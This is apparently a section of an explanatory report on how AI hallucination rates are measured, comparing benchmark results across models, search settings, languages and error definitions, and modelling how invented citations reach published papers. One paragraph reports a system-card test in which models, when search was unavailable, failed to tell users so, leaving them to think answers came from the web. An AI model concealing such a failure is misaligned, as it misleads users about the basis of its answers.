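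Even a full product name may not identify the model that wrote an answer. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) describes a set-up for Claude Fable 5.1 in which safety filters send blocked biology requests to another model, Claude Opus 5.

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer, so the share of right answers isn't enough to work out the share of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without search. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which means it gets 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it gets fewer right, about 59%, but only 5% wrong.

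The balance can also shift between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Claude Mythos 5 on the public part of the same test, which contributed to its higher rates of both right and wrong answers. Its net score stayed about the same.

### Web search

Search prevents invented references much better than it prevents false descriptions of real ones. Fan and colleagues counted these errors separately on research questions, recording a reference failure if the cited work did not exist or was cited with wrong details, and a content failure if the source did not support the claim.

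| Model | Reference failures without search | Reference failures with search | Content failures without search | Content failures with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search cut reference failures by about four-fifths for both models, but more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Claude also cited more encyclopaedia-style pages, while GPT found more research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from citing sources that a journal editor would not want.

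The benefit of search varied with the subject and the model. On medical guidelines, search cut the share of hallucinated claims from 74% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 86% to 29% for Claude Opus 4.5. On legal questions, Claude's rate fell from 45% to 33%, but GPT-5.2's went from 34% to 36%. In coding, the share of faulty answers fell from 32% to 16% for GPT-5.2 but went from 26% to 29% for Claude. Readers therefore can't estimate the rate for a tool with search by applying a standard reduction to a rate from an older test without it.

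Search can also fail without the user knowing, so a user might assume that an answer came from the web when it came from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that normally requires search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

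### Memory, supplied documents, long chats and code

A model that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. The table shows results for six of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates. The last column gives the share of longer responses that failed when a model had to rely only on a supplied document.

| Model | Wrong from memory | Declined from memory | Wrong with search | Declined with search | Failed on a supplied document |
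|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 1% | 12% | 4% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 2% | 24% | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 9% | 30% |
| o3 | 41% | 2% | 18% | 7% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 14% | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 10% | 23% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most wrong answers of the six models when answering from memory, but nearly the fewest when using search. OpenAI's o3 gave slightly more right answers from memory than GPT-5 did, but failed more than twice as often when working from supplied documents. So a model's score on a general knowledge quiz is a poor guide to how faithfully it will summarise a paper.

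The columns are harder to compare because the questions differ and Cheng and colleagues chose them to be hard. They kept a memory question only if five other models had all answered it wrong, and dropped search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This makes the percentages much higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

Fan and colleagues found that, on tasks that required citations, hallucinations became more common with each follow-up question, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. An author who drafts text over a long chat may therefore get more errors than single-question tests suggest.

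In coding, the rate fell as the conversation went on. The first request was usually broad, such as building a whole program, while later ones asked for a specific fix and gave the model less opportunity to make things up.

AI-generated code contains errors that closely resemble faulty references. A model may tell the user to install a software package that does not exist, much as it might cite a nonexistent paper. It may also call a nonexistent function from a real package, such as `read_jsonl` in the data-analysis package pandas, which is more like citing a real paper for something it does not contain. In the HalluHard tests, models made more errors with functions than with packages. Fan and colleagues suggest that package names and paper titles appear online far more often than details of what a function does or a paper found.

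On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 32% of coding answers and 75% of research claims. These figures don't show that its code was more reliable than its prose, because the coding rate is measured per answer rather than per claim and excludes ordinary bugs. HalluHard's overall average is hard to interpret because it combines the two kinds of rate.

### Subject and obscurity

Differences in hallucination rates between subjects can come from the choice of questions. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated about a third of its legal claims and about three-quarters of its medical and research claims. But the legal questions came from sources such as bar exams, while half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

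Fan and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, science and research papers. The results depended on whether the question concerned something real but obscure or something fictitious, with no clear pattern by subject. On art and research papers, where both kinds of question were worded the same way, models tended to decline questions about fictitious works but guessed about obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model's training data usually contains traces of an obscure work, so a guess has some chance of being right.

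The finding that models do worse on obscure facts fits the results on references, where GPT-4o invented far more citations for body dysmorphic disorder than for depression. A rate measured on depression would therefore mislead someone writing about a rarer disorder in the same field. The finding about obscure facts is more likely to apply to other models and tasks than a rate for "medicine" or "law".

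### Language

Most hallucination tests are in English, so it is unclear how far their results apply to languages with less text online. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) makes this point and tests five models on one collection of questions in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The benchmark measures whether answers are faithful to a supplied text, not whether they are true.

Errors are also harder to detect in some languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that models recognised hallucinations best in English and worst in Hindi. If an automatic checker misses more errors in Hindi than in English, a model could appear equally reliable in both languages when it is not.

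A low error rate can also reflect refusals to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page about one of Anthropic's system cards, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on a multilingual test of facts. The model was wrong on 12.1% of questions but answered "unsure" on 55.2%, so it was right on at most about a third. A low error rate on such a test doesn't mean that the model can write well-informed text in every language.

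None of these results shows how often models invent references in, for example, a literature review in Icelandic. The rate may be higher than in English, but they can't be used to estimate it.

### What counts as an error

Two fair ways of counting errors in the same answers can give different estimates of how much a model has improved. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models on real ChatGPT requests, with web access. With o3, 12.7% of individual claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. With GPT-5-thinking, these rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. The first rate fell by a factor of about 2.8 and the second by about 4.6.

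The term "hallucination rate" can mislead even more. On AA-Omniscience it means the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave false answers to 37% of all the questions, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right.

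A model's score can also change because the test has changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, and most models' scores fell as a result. A reader comparing scores from before and after the change could wrongly conclude that the models had got worse.

The choice of test cases also affects the measured error rate. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use, so only the comparison between the models is informative.

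### From a model's output to a published paper

Human checking is the hardest condition to match, because it varies with the author and the deadline. Its effect on references can be written as a simple product:

share of all references that are invented = share that come from a model × share of those that are invented × share of the invented ones that authors miss

If 5% of references come straight from a model, 20% of those are invented, and authors miss 30% of the invented ones, then 0.3% of all references are invented ones that authors missed (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003). These inputs and those in the table are illustrative, not measured.

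| Case | From a model | Invented by the model | Missed by authors | Invented share of all references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Wider use | 15% | 20% | 30% | 0.90% |
| Better model | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.075% |
| Less checking | 5% | 20% | 60% | 0.60% |
| Better model, wider use | 25% | 5% | 30% | 0.375% |
| Better model, wider use, less checking | 25% | 5% | 60% | 0.75% |
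| Much better model, wider use, less checking | 25% | 0.5% | 60% | 0.075% |

In the fifth row, the model invents references at a quarter of the starting rate, but authors use it five times as much, so the prevalence of invented references rises by a quarter. This may partly explain why invented references in published papers were still increasing in early 2026, even though newer models invented fewer. However, if all references from other sources are real, the prevalence can't exceed the model's rate. With a model that invents one reference in 1,000, the prevalence would be at most 0.1%, even if authors took every reference from the model and checked none.

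An audit of published papers can't show how often a model invents references unless someone also measures how authors use the model and check its references. A prevalence of 0.3% would also result if 30% of references came from a model, 2% of those were invented and authors missed half of the invented ones.

The average share of invented references that authors miss can rise without any individual author becoming less careful, if careless authors write a growing share of papers. Zhao and colleagues compared authors who cited invented works with similar authors who did not. Compared with the years before 2023, the first group's output in 2025 had grown by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 relative to the second group's, depending on the collection.

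Zhao and colleagues also argue that the prevalence of errors in science probably understates the problem in less structured fields, because science has good indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. People plausibly miss a larger share of errors in fields with weaker checks, but errors could still be less prevalent there if writers use models less or cite fewer obscure sources.

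### Do people catch fewer errors as models improve?

Better models may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. The HalluHard results give indirect evidence for the second point. GPT-5.2 Thinking had 2.6 content failures for every reference failure without search, and about eight with it. Content failures take longer to find because someone has to read the source. Two postgraduate students who checked about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.

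That evidence describes the errors but doesn't measure how well readers catch them. Huang and colleagues showed that specialists can miss many planted errors. But to show that readers catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, researchers would have to give comparable readers text from weaker and stronger models and count the errors they miss. OpenAI's test on reported errors can't settle this either, because it starts from errors that users noticed.

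If a new model invents far fewer references, less careful checking by authors is unlikely to cancel out the improvement. For example, if an old model invents 20 of every 100 references and the author misses 30% of those, six fake references remain. If a new model invents only five, no more than five remain, even if the author checks none of the references.

Reduced vigilance is a greater danger for unsupported claims because the improvement is smaller. Search reduced GPT-5.2's content failures on research questions from 73.8% to 51.6%. Suppose authors caught 40% of them before and, trusting the new tool more, only 10% afterwards. The rate of unsupported claims left in the text would then rise slightly, from about 44% to 46%. These catch rates are hypothetical, but they show that a fairly ordinary loss of vigilance could offset the gain.

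### Which early claims still hold?

There is good reason to treat the older percentages as obsolete. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely fabricate citations when given the same prompts that led GPT-3.5 to fabricate 55% of its citations, so the 55% figure does not describe current models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1%. That is close to the maximum possible, because about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong. Jung and colleagues warn that error rates depend on the model, version, task and date, and that readers should not generalise them to systems that keep changing.

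The mechanism behind the errors carries over to newer models much better. They still produce plausible text by predicting words, and they still tend to guess when a fact is obscure but not entirely unfamiliar. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, current models guessed in this way despite being far stronger than GPT-3.5.

Models from late 2025 still invented sources, got details wrong and misdescribed real papers, but the proportions of these errors had changed. Search has made misdescribed papers much more prominent, so advice from 2023 that concentrates on whether references exist now covers less of the problem.

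Within one generation of a developer's models, the larger ones usually make fewer errors. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, for example, Haiku hallucinated more than Sonnet, and Sonnet more than Opus. Ranking tasks by how many errors they produce is less dependable, because the order can change from one model to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on supplied documents than on the memory questions, while Gemini 3 Pro did the reverse on the same two sets.

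The early claim that ChatGPT's knowledge stops in 2021 fails most of these checks. It was true of ChatGPT in early 2023, but not of later models or of tools that search. The limit also mattered less when a model was asked to shorten a supplied paper, which need not be in its training data, than when it was asked for the latest trials.

The more general claim, that a model without search has no information about events after its training, still holds. But it explains less than the phrase "limited knowledge" suggests, because models often fail to recall facts they have stored, as Calderon and colleagues found. An author writing in late 2026 can fairly warn that a chatbot without search may miss recent studies, but should give the training cutoff of the model in question, not 2021.
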